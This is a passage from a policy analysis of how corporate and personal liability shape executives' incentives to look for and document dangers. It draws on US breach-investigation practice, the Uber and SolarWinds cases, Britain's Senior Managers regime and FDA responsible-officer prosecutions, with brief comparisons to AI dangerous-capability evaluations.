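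The EPA's policy can even set an executive's interests against her company's. If the company discloses a violation, the agency may agree not to recommend prosecuting it, but can still recommend prosecuting individual managers. The company loses this protection if senior officials were consciously involved in the violation or willfully blind to it. An executive who ignored early warnings could reduce the company's fine by approving a disclosure, but give prosecutors evidence against herself. This conflict might partly explain low disclosure rates for serious violations, but the studies did not separate the company's legal risk from its managers'.

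Protecting employees who report can also increase an executive's risk of liability, because engineers who can report safely are more likely to tell her about a danger. If she is liable only for what she knows, she has a reason to discourage them, perhaps by making the reporting system slow or never responding to reports. She would have less power to do this under a law like Denmark's, which requires staff to report to the regulator.

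## What security chiefs, breach lawyers and bank managers say they do

A Danish air traffic controller can report her own mistake frankly because prosecutors cannot use the report against her. A hacked American company has no such protection. Its customers may sue, and their lawyers can demand whatever the company wrote about how the attack happened. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) uses 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 to describe how this affects what companies write down.

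*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper presented at a computer security conference, is based on the same interviews. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. They came from about two-thirds of the law firms and investigation firms that worked with more than two of the cyber insurers studied. Most were outside advisers, and none were the companies' own general counsels. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what advisers tell companies to do than of what executives want.

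### How lawyers came to direct investigations

After a hack in the United States, an outside lawyer often hires and directs the technical investigators who work out how the attackers got in. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020. The main reason is legal privilege, which can cover the investigators' work if a lawyer hires them to help her advise the company. The company's claim to privilege is weaker if it hires them directly.

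Insurers helped make this arrangement standard. Early breaches mostly exposed personal data, and lawsuits were among the largest costs, so insurers sent their customers to a lawyer first. The emergency number on a cyber insurance policy often connects the caller to a law firm. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, has since become the most common problem. It leads to fewer lawsuits, but lawyers still run the response.

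Investigators depend on breach lawyers for work. In 2022, one law firm was on the approved lists of about 80 percent of the insurers that Woods and colleagues examined. One investigator told the researchers that he considered the lawyer his most important client, ahead of the hacked company. Some lawyers at larger firms suspected that breach specialists exaggerate the importance of privilege because doing so keeps them in charge.

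### Fewer and blander reports

None of the 23 lawyers interviewed in the study's second stage always encouraged investigators to write a final report. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked him for a formal report less than one time in twenty, because he would have to "document all the screw ups" in it.

Many lawyers blamed recent court rulings, especially one in 2020 about a breach at the bank Capital One. The court ordered the bank to hand over its investigators' report because, as Woods and colleagues summarize the ruling, business needs rather than legal ones had driven the work. One lawyer said about 75 percent of his cases produced a written report before the ruling, and no more than 25 percent did afterward. His figures are from memory, but the timing suggests that companies put less in writing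 when they expect opponents to read it.

Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a server was vulnerable. Some of this editing may improve accuracy, since investigators' first guesses are often wrong. One chief executive immediately blamed a hack on his IT director's computer, but later analysis showed that the attackers had got in before that computer was compromised.

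Recommendations worry lawyers even more than findings. One lawyer gave the example of investigators who suggest nine improvements to a client that makes only three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Without the list, the company is no safer, but negligence is harder to prove. Lawyers therefore often ask investigators to give their recommendations by telephone or in a slide presentation.

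Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company had been breached despite good security. Several said they would be unlikely to ask for one if security had been extremely poor or a lawsuit was likely. The existing reports are therefore misleading as a group, because the companies with the most to learn are the least likely to have one.

### Testing before a breach

Companies also test their security before anything goes wrong, for example by paying specialists to try to break in. Lawyers told the researchers that courts rarely treat the results as privileged. If fear of lawsuits discourages companies from looking for danger, the effect should be most obvious in this kind of testing.

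Most of the people interviewed thought this risk was more theoretical than real, and that the benefit of better security far outweighed the small chance that a test report would later help a plaintiff. A few lawyers worried that clients might skip tests, but they mostly described changing how the results were worded. Several tried to keep out bright red warnings and other dramatic language, which they thought security firms used to sell more services. After one terrible test result, a lawyer told the team, "we don't want a final report, just keep this in draft form."

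These accounts give much stronger evidence for two of the three feared responses, moving tests under lawyers and recording findings less candidly, than for the third, testing less. A dangerous-capability evaluation is closer to a security test than to a breach investigation, because it happens before any harm, when the company can still fix what it finds. However, a company that skips security tests may lose a great deal to hackers, while an AI company that misses a danger may lose much less than the public does, so its own interest in testing could be weaker.

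After a breach, lawyers seem to narrow the investigation. Investigators said they were wary of proposing tests beyond those the lawyer had requested. One lawyer spoke approvingly of the investigation firms he worked with, which "don't turn over every single rock." Going through a lawyer for each request also takes time, and one investigator warned that some digital evidence may disappear before he gets permission to collect it.

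### What companies fail to learn

Lawyers often restrict discussion to a small group of decision makers to strengthen a later claim of privilege, so technical staff may never hear the findings in full. Employees who know the network best may join a call, answer a question and have to leave. Investigators and insurers compared this to a game of telephone, because lawyers often get technical advice wrong when they pass it on. Some advice, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, is also impossible to give aloud.

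A written report also helps technical staff make the case for paying for a security measure, because they can show management that outside experts recommended it. In one example, the staff already wanted a particular measure, so the investigator made it the report's top recommendation. Without a written report, a successor may not know that anyone proposed the measure.

Insurers and regulators also learn less about breaches. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest US cyber insurers received an investigators' report in under 5 percent of claims, so it had little evidence about which defenses work. A regulator said he asked for reports only half-heartedly because most of the time nobody had written one.

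Lawyers disputed how much harm this does. Many said that a conversation or a lawyer's memo was enough, and that investigators' recommendations were often obvious or copied from earlier reports. Both sides have a financial interest, since investigators can use their recommendations to sell further services and lawyers get business by offering secrecy. Woods and colleagues didn't measure whether companies with written reports suffered fewer later attacks, and they had little confidence that participants could identify the effects on security, partly because people avoid blaming their own profession.

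The interviews are better evidence of what lawyers do than of the consequences. Lawyers, investigators, insurers and a regulator all said written reports were uncommon, although they disagreed about whether that was a problem. The lawyers had little reason to invent a practice that makes them look secretive. But Schwarcz and colleagues did not record how many people declined an interview, and they acknowledge that interviews cannot establish exactly how common a practice is or what causes it.

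The lawyers mainly feared that plaintiffs would sue the company and prove it negligent. They sometimes also mentioned regulators, bad publicity or an insurer refusing to pay. Their reported motives concern risks to their clients, not the risk that an executive might go to prison, so these interviews are strong evidence about company liability but only suggestive about personal liability. They also suggest that a modest risk can change behavior, because few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits and many of those lawsuits settle before opponents can demand documents.

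### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024) describes the prosecution of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, as the first criminal case against a corporate official for his handling of a hack.

*United States v. Sullivan* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court opinion, describes what happened. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. Sullivan joined the company in 2015 and testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data. In October 2016 hackers got in by a route similar to the one used in 2014 and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people.

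Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the hack. Sullivan and some of his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty program, which normally rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel, and he approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had not downloaded any data. The chief executive learned that they had, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

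In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' crime. He faced up to eight years in prison, according to Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*. The judge instead gave him three years of probation, according to Dissent's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for June 29 shows that it declined to hear his appeal.

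Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether he had one. Uber had such a duty, and the court was sure that any jury that convicted Sullivan for withholding the information would also have found that he willfully caused Uber to break its duty. An executive can therefore be guilty of hiding a danger even if the law requires only the company to disclose it.

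Sullivan's conviction does not make it a crime to suffer a breach or to have many written warnings about one. He would have avoided this charge if he had promptly told the FTC about the breach. The case gives security chiefs a strong reason to report what they find when an agency is already investigating, but no new reason to look for problems.

Sullivan's case also illustrates a risk of making executives vouch for safety. He had just testified about encryption when the breach contradicted his testimony, and the court quoted a remark made at the time that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions." An executive who has personally assured a regulator that a system is safe may feel more pressure to hide later evidence that it isn't. A rule that requires such assurances should make them easy to correct.

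### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued another security chief, Timothy Brown, and his company, SolarWinds, over what the company told investors. SolarWinds is a software company that was at the center of a massive cyberattack. NYU Law's *SolarWinds Corporation* quotes the SEC's allegation of "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and misleading statements about them. As evidence, the SEC contrasted the public statements with franker internal assessments, including some of Brown's own presentations.

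A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. The judge let the remaining fraud claims, about a narrow set of security statements, proceed against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). Instead, the SEC permanently dropped the case on November 20, 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

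Brown paid no penalty to the SEC, but he spent two years as a defendant. A security chief who wants to avoid the same experience could make sure that public statements match what her staff say internally, or she could get her staff to say less. Getting them to say less is easier, and breach lawyers already recommend it. The dismissal reduces the pressure to do either, since it suggests that the SEC has become less interested in such cases.

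Neither case shows how other security chiefs behaved afterward. Sullivan's case involved a cover-up, which most executives can easily avoid. Brown's may have worried security chiefs more, because nearly all of them write internal assessments that are less favorable than the security claims on their company's website. Most of the interviews with lawyers that Schwarcz and colleagues quote took place in early 2022, before Sullivan's conviction and the SEC's suit, so they cannot show whether either made security chiefs more cautious.

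### British bank managers and reasonable steps

Britain has tried to make executives responsible before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making." The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. In *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, the law scholar Hickman (2022) describes it as a move from collective responsibility toward individual accountability.

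The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, describes the regime in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA or its sister agency, the Financial Conduct Authority, must approve each senior manager. She has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is in charge of what. She must take reasonable steps to control her part of the business and oversee the people she delegates to, and she must tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. The firm certifies every year that less senior staff in important jobs are fit to do them.

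Suppose a bank's head of operations is responsible for moving its accounts to a new computer system, and the system fails. Her statement of responsibilities shows that the move was her job, so she can't blame a committee. Supervisors will ask what she did to prevent the failure. Minutes showing that she demanded test results, questioned a bad one and delayed the launch would help her. A warning she ignored would hurt her, but saying she heard no warnings would be a poor defense if a competent manager would have asked for them.

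The duty resembles negligence, with the manager's responsibilities fixed in advance. In the earlier numerical example, a negligence rule encouraged an officer to test only if a court would treat not testing as careless. British regulators can treat a failure to check that way. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed the supplier running the new system, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

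Records help a manager because the regulator may ask about a decision years later, when she can't remember exactly what she knew. But the regulator has to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps, so sparse records don't automatically make her liable. A manager who has behaved badly may still prefer to put little in writing. Under this duty, keeping records mainly benefits managers who have acted carefully or expect to.

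### What British managers told their regulator

The PRA's evaluation drew on a survey of 140 firms, interviews and its own data. About 95 percent of the managers and firms that answered said the regime had changed behavior for the better. But the question was whether there had been "meaningful change in behaviours among regulated financial institutions," so a manager could say yes without having changed anything herself. The published charts on behavior and daily practice don't show whether anyone ran more tests, heard more bad news or wrote it down more candidly.

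The regulated firms were also answering their own regulator, which the PRA admits is a reason for caution. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, an article for a professional body, that the sample covered less than 10 percent of about 1,500 institutions. The sample size seems a smaller problem, since 120 varied firms can give a reasonable picture if they answer honestly. A much larger survey by the same regulator would have the same bias.

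Some firms reported more specific improvements, such as clearer board responsibilities and better handovers between senior staff. Better handovers could well improve the record of danger, because a manager about to become accountable for a department has a reason to ask for a list of its unsolved problems, and the person leaving has a reason to provide one so that nobody can accuse her of hiding them. But the PRA offers these improvements only as examples and does not count how many firms made them.

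Bank employees gave a more modest account in a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. These employees had less reason than their managers to please the regulator. However, the survey covered a growing range of employees and had no comparison group outside the regime, so the increase may have had other causes.

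Firms have been less forthcoming when the regime requires them to report misconduct. They must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, including with a formal written warning or a pay cut. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 such notifications about senior managers, or about one a year for every 2,200 of the roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA calls the total modest but does not know how many there should have been.

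Perhaps few managers broke the rules, but firms also have a reason to deal with misconduct informally. A formal warning triggers a notification. Future employers must also request a reference covering the previous six years, and the warning may appear in it. Firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone with a bad reference, and employees were sensitive to negative comments. A quiet conversation leaves no such record, which is also why breach lawyers prefer telephone calls.

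Enforcement has been limited too. From January 2016 to late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 people, and 16 of the investigations were still open at the time of the evaluation. Most completed cases involved conduct under older rules. The PRA says it relies mainly on supervision, in which staff name the manager responsible for fixing a problem and then ask her about it. About 70 percent of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A manager who expects regular questions may keep better records even if she thinks a fine is unlikely.

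HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a consultation published in July 2025, proposes to reduce the regime's burden on firms without undermining high standards. It also notes that regulators have begun deciding applications from new senior managers faster. Faster approvals should not affect candor much, but cutting back the statements of responsibilities would affect it more, because supervisors use them to identify whom to question.

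### Why one group writes less and the other has reason to write more

American breach lawyers worry most about a report being read by a plaintiff who wants money. The report can help the plaintiff, and the law usually doesn't penalize the company for not having one. A British bank manager expects her supervisor to ask what she did, and a written answer may protect her. The supervisor will probably notice if she has no answer, whereas a plaintiff may never learn what an unwritten report would have said.

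The American interviews support this explanation. Some lawyers said they were more willing to have investigators write a report if the client was under close regulatory scrutiny, since it could show that the company had taken the breach seriously. Their accounts are better evidence than the contrast between the two countries, which differ in many other ways. For example, Woods and colleagues heard anecdotally that lawyers play a smaller part in breach investigations outside the United States, so British banks might keep fuller records than American companies even without personal liability.

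The contrast therefore can't show that personal liability produces more candid records than company liability. Sullivan faced personal liability and hid the evidence, while some American companies wrote reports for regulators when only the company was at risk. Candor seems to depend at least as much on what the authority examines and who else can read the answer as on who is liable.

Some of the extra writing may also be for show. Managers who know what a supervisor wants to see can fill a file with meeting minutes and signed assurances, much as people in the accountability experiments shifted toward the views of a known audience. One American lawyer said that when European privacy law or US health privacy law requires a company to document a breach, he has a separate report prepared instead of using the privileged one. A British manager could likewise keep a careful file for her supervisor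 and discuss her worst doubts in person.

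## The responsible corporate officer doctrine and prosecutions of drug executives

The responsible corporate officer doctrine in US food and drug law is stricter on paper than the British duty to take reasonable steps. Ignorance is no defense, so an officer should gain little from staying uninformed. In practice, whether ignorance helps an officer depends a good deal on whom prosecutors charge and how judges sentence them.

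### Dotterweich, Park and the duty to look

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs wholesale, repackaged them and sold them under its own label. A jury convicted him on two counts of shipping a misbranded drug and one of shipping an adulterated drug, but could not agree on a verdict against the company. The law firm WilmerHale notes that all three counts came from a single order. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four, accepting that the law could punish someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger." The Court declined to define which employees stand in that relation, trusting prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

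The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found a similar infestation in Baltimore, and the agency wrote again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial, was convicted on all five counts and paid a fine of $50 for each.

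According to the Court, officers with enough authority must "seek out and remedy violations" and, above all, take measures to prevent them. An officer who claims she was powerless must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power to prevent or correct the violation. Delegating the job to subordinates did not excuse Park. The Court observed that even if he could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have kept 16 warehouses free of elementary sanitary problems.

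But Park's trial shows why knowledge can matter even when the law does not require it. He testified he had relied on dependable people. Prosecutors answered with the 1970 letter, which showed he already had reason to doubt his system. The Court approved this use of the letter because juries "may demand more than corporate bylaws to find culpability." An officer who had never received such a letter would have had a better chance with the jury.

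The basic offense is a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in prison. Subject to Inquiry (2025), a legal blog, explains that prosecutors need not show any intent. If the defendant intended to defraud or mislead either customers or the FDA, the crime is a felony, with a maximum of three years under the basic provision. The doctrine reduces the legal advantage of ignorance, but an officer who finds a dangerous result and hides it from the FDA still risks a heavier penalty than one who never ordered the test.

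Very few executives face this kind of liability. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, count only three federal statutes that impose it. Some writers want to extend the idea. Slabe (2026) is one of them, in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, though his proposed offense would apply to companies.

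### DeCoster and the missing egg tests

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) comes closest to punishing executives for failing to test. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The government estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg.

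The company had been testing its barns and hens for years. Some tests came back positive in 2006, and positive results became more frequent until 2010. Until July 2010, no law required the company to test its eggs after a positive result. It tested eggs once before then, in April 2009, after learning of an outbreak at a restaurant it supplied, and the sample was negative. The DeCosters hired consultants, cleaned barns and gave the hens a second vaccine, but they kept selling eggs and tested no more of them until the law changed.

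Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor as responsible officers. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated, but the judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The judge found that sanitation was "egregious," that the two men had ignored the barn results by not testing the eggs, and that they knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors. The appeals court upheld the sentences two to one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017).

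The DeCoster case somewhat favors the doctrine's supporters, because failing to look was itself part of the fault. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the DeCosters had deliberately avoided the truth about the eggs, as the rule on willful blindness would have required.

However, the failure to test the eggs looked so bad because the company had tested the barns. Without the barn results, the judge would still have had evidence of the bribes, the rodents and the manure piled to the rafters, so the convictions would probably have stood, but he would have had one less reason to send anyone to prison. Jack DeCoster also decided which barns to test, and an executive in his position could take the case as a reason to test either more eggs or fewer barns.

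The judges disagreed about what the law punishes. Judge Murphy, in the main opinion, found the DeCosters negligent. Judge Gruender, who supplied the second vote, thought the doctrine always requires negligence, because imprisoning an officer purely for a subordinate's act would raise serious constitutional doubts. Judge Beam, dissenting, saw "almost wholly nonculpable conduct." The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* still states that the government need not prove even negligence. On Gruender's reading, the doctrine encourages testing only where courts treat a failure to test as negligent, as they did here.

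### Whom prosecutors charge

The government has long told courts and companies that it will not use this power to its full extent. In a lecture on the history of FDA prosecutions, *7th Annual Eric M. Blumberg Memorial Lecture*, Cooper (2019) quotes the government's brief in *Park*. The government explained there that the FDA would ordinarily not recommend prosecuting an official unless he had become aware of possible violations, often because the FDA had told him, and had then failed to correct them. A year later, Sam Fine, an FDA official, listed evidence of knowledge or intent among the factors the agency weighed.

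Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s and much less after that, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). In March 2010 the FDA's commissioner wrote to a senator that an internal committee had recommended more misdemeanor cases against responsible officials. The law firm Hogan Lovells took the letter as a sign of renewed interest. The FDA published charging criteria in 2011.

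The current manual tells staff to consider the official's position, her relationship to the violation and her authority to prevent or correct it. Knowledge and participation are not required, but they "may be relevant" to the decision. Staff should also ask whether the violation

- caused or could cause harm to the public
- is obvious
- reflects a pattern of illegal behavior or a failure to heed warnings
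- is widespread
- is serious

The remaining factors are the strength of the case and whether it is a prudent use of the agency's resources.

FDA's Park doctrine criteria count against an officer who ignored a warning. None of them covers whether she looked for danger, although the one about "obvious" violations would count against an officer who could have seen the problem by walking through the warehouse. If only a costly test would reveal a danger, the criteria give her little reason to order it. They also don't bind the agency, which is why FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases "Non-binding" Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) complained that they give potential defendants neither guidance nor comfort.

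Daval and colleagues searched legal databases and press releases for prosecutions of drug and device executives under the doctrine since 2000. They found 13 executives at six companies. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. The government alleged that ten of the 13 were complicit or personally involved, although the doctrine did not require it to prove this. The other three were all Purdue executives. An earlier review by the lawyer Sgambato (2018) covered ten years and all industries that the FDA regulates. It also found that the government had mainly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violations.

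The search could have missed unpublished cases, and it could not detect cases in which prosecutors threatened to use the doctrine but settled for another charge. It also left out food companies such as Quality Egg. But Daval and colleagues found that only one of the 16 largest drug-company settlements involving violations of the Act between 2000 and 2015 led to convictions of individual executives under the doctrine.

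The offense doesn't require knowledge, but prosecutors mostly charge people who seem to have known about the violation. This practice restores much of the incentive to stay ignorant, because a lower chance of prosecution has the same effect as the smaller penalty for unknowing officers in the earlier numerical example.

### How prosecutors used companies' own evidence

The best-known cases differ in what the company's records contained and what prosecutors had to prove with them. The table includes several cases that did not use the doctrine, to show how much heavier the penalties can be when prosecutors prove knowledge.

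| Company and year of plea or verdict | Convictions of executives | Sentence | What the case rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue Frederick, 2007 | Three for misdemeanor misbranding | Probation, community service and $34.5 million between them | The doctrine alone |
| Synthes and Norian, 2009 to 2011 | Four for misdemeanors over an unapproved use of a device | 5 to 9 months in prison | The doctrine for guilt, knowledge for the sentence |
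| InterMune, 2009 | One for wire fraud | Probation, including six months at home, and a $20,000 fine | Proof of intent |
| Quality Egg, 2014 | Two for misdemeanor sale of adulterated food | 3 months in prison and $100,000 each | The doctrine, with findings of negligence |
| Peanut Corporation of America, 2014 | The president and others for fraud and felony food crimes | 28 years in prison for the president | Proof of knowledge and intent |
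| Insys, 2019 | Five at trial for racketeering conspiracy | Up to 5½ years in prison | Proof of knowledge and intent |

Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a felony and admitted that some of its supervisors and employees had misleadingly promoted the drug as less addictive than other opioids. Its president, chief lawyer and former medical chief pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanor and did not admit knowing about the false claims. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2007) protested that prosecutors had gone well beyond earlier practice by charging the executives without evidence that they had ignored warnings.

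Career prosecutors had concluded from company documents, however, that Purdue learned of significant abuse of the drug soon after its launch in 1996, according to a prosecution memo that became public in 2018. They recommended felony charges against the three executives, but senior Justice Department officials did not support the recommendation. The only drug case that rested wholly on the executives' positions may therefore have started as a case about what they knew and ended in a compromise. A misdemeanor plea can suit both sides in such a case, because prosecutors do not have to prove intent and the executive avoids a felony record.

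Synthes, a device maker, had surgeons try a bone cement made by its subsidiary Norian on fractured spines without the FDA's approval for that use. Prosecutors alleged that internal pilot studies had already shown that the cement could cause clots in human blood in a test tube, and that such clots lodged in the lungs of a pig. Patients then died during surgery. Daval and colleagues count two deaths, one of which the company had not reported, while the indictment counted three. Four executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. The judge sent all four to prison, emphasizing that they had continued despite knowing that their conduct was illegal and dangerous.

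The pilot studies helped to justify the prison terms in the Synthes case only because the company went ahead despite the results. If it had stopped after the pig study, the same results would have been evidence of care. An executive could wrongly conclude from the case that it is safer not to run such studies.

The case against Scott Harkonen, InterMune's chief executive, was about how he described a trial result. The company had tested its drug Actimmune on patients with a fatal lung disease, and the trial missed its main goal. Harkonen had staff analyze the results further, and they found that fewer patients with mild to moderate disease had died on the drug. In August 2002 InterMune announced that the data demonstrated a survival benefit and a 70 percent reduction in deaths in that group. FDA staff had already told the company that the trial would not support approval.

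A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud in 2009 but acquitted him of felony misbranding. President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Harkonen's supporters argued that prosecuting a scientist over the interpretation of accurate figures would discourage people from discussing their data. That worry is reasonable, but the case concerned a public announcement. A candid internal memo about the failed clinical trial would not have caused him legal trouble if the announcement had matched it.

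Insys made a fentanyl spray for cancer pain and paid doctors to prescribe it, disguising the payments as speaking fees. It kept spreadsheets comparing what it paid each doctor with the revenue from that doctor's prescriptions, and recorded calls showed staff misleading insurers about patients' diagnoses. In 2019, after two former executives testified for the government, a jury convicted the founder, John Kapoor, and four colleagues. This evidence was a record of the scheme itself, so we can learn little from the case about how executives treat test results.

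Safety tests were central to the prosecution of Stewart Parnell, president of Peanut Corporation of America. Salmonella in the company's products sickened at least 714 people, and nine died. The company had shipped some lots before the test results arrived and others after positive tests. It also gave customers certificates showing clean results that were not from the lots they bought. When Parnell heard that results were late, he wrote in an email, "just ship it." Two of his plant managers pleaded guilty and testified.

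Parnell's 28-year sentence was 112 times as long as Jack DeCoster's. The deaths account for some of the difference, but without proof of deception prosecutors would have had only the misdemeanors, which carry a maximum of a year each. An executive who tests her product and throws away the bad lots has nothing to fear from the longer sentences. But an executive who suspects that she will ship the product whatever the result does better in court if she never tests, even though it is most important that the law get executives like her to test.

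### Exclusion from federal health programs

For a drug executive, the most serious consequence of a misdemeanor conviction can be exclusion from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can impose this after the criminal case. The programs will then not pay for anything she provides, and few drug companies would employ her. The FDA can also sometimes bar people with misdemeanor convictions from parts of the industry.

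HHS excluded the three Purdue executives for 20 years, later reduced to 15 and then 12. They sued, and in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that HHS could exclude them. The statute covers misdemeanors "relating to" fraud, and the executives had been convicted of failing to prevent the company's fraud, though they had not admitted to fraud themselves. But the court also found that HHS had not adequately explained why it chose 12 years, far longer than the exclusions in earlier cases it had cited, and sent that question back.

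In *Pharmaceutical Industry Executives Face Enforcement Risks Under The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, the lawyer Witten warned that managers and in-house lawyers could face the same treatment even if they had done nothing wrong themselves. A Federalist Society article called the exclusion a possible lifetime ban on people who were never proved to have known of any wrongdoing. If the threat of exclusion is credible, it reduces the incentive to stay ignorant more than a short prison term would, because HHS can exclude even an officer who pleads guilty to the lesser offense to avoid a finding of knowledge.

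### Tests and reports that the law requires

Drug executives have fewer chances to avoid evidence of danger than executives in the models, because other rules require much of the testing. Before selling a new drug, a company must test its safety and run adequate, well-controlled trials to show that it works. During trials, the company must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

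After the FDA approves a drug, the company must review reports of harm from any source, including foreign doctors and scientific journals, and keep written procedures for doing so. It must report serious and unexpected events within 15 days, whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. FDA rules also allow the company to state that a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. That makes candor easier, because an employee can record a death without first deciding who was at fault. If new safety concerns arise, the agency can order further studies.

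Failing to make a required report violates the Act, so prosecutors can use the doctrine against the officer responsible for reporting. HHS (2026) also lists rules on submitting clinical trial information among those the FDA can enforce through the Act's criminal provisions. Inspectors can notice a missing report or trial fairly easily.

These duties probably explain more of the testing in this industry than the doctrine does. The Quality Egg case suggests this, because the company tested its eggs only once before a rule required testing. But a company may still avoid questions the FDA doesn't ask, such as what happens when surgeons use a bone cement in an unapproved way. It can also run a required trial and withhold some of the results. In 2012 the drug maker GSK settled for $3 billion after pleading guilty to unlawful promotion and failing to disclose safety data, according to *Corporate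 practices and health*. Daval and colleagues note that prosecutors charged none of its officers.

### Certifications in corporate integrity agreements

When a drug company settles a fraud case, it often signs a corporate integrity agreement with HHS. The company promises, usually for five years, to run a compliance program and report on it, and HHS agrees not to exclude it from federal health programs. Many of these agreements also require the heads of departments such as sales and medical affairs to sign a certification every year that they understand the rules and that, to the best of their knowledge, their departments follow them. A manager who can't sign must explain in writing what is wrong and what the company is doing about it.

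These certifications closely resemble the sub-certifications that spread after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and they have the same weakness, since a manager who has heard of no problems can sign honestly. A manager who refuses to sign must explain why, which is more useful because it puts a private doubt into a document that the company has to send to the government. The company can face a fixed penalty for a false certification, and a manager who knowingly lies to the government in one risks prosecution.

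GSK's 2012 agreement went further by letting the company take back executives' bonuses for serious misconduct, including misconduct by their subordinates, so an executive could lose money over something she had not known about. Like most integrity agreements, though, it mainly covered how the company promoted its drugs and charged for them, not whether the company looked for dangers in them.

The agreements do not reliably prevent further violations. Pfizer had already signed three when it signed another in 2009 as part of a $2.3 billion settlement. That sum equaled less than three weeks of the company's sales, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. The repeat offenses don't show what effect certification alone has, because each agreement combines it with many other duties.

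### Is the doctrine fair, and does it discourage testing?

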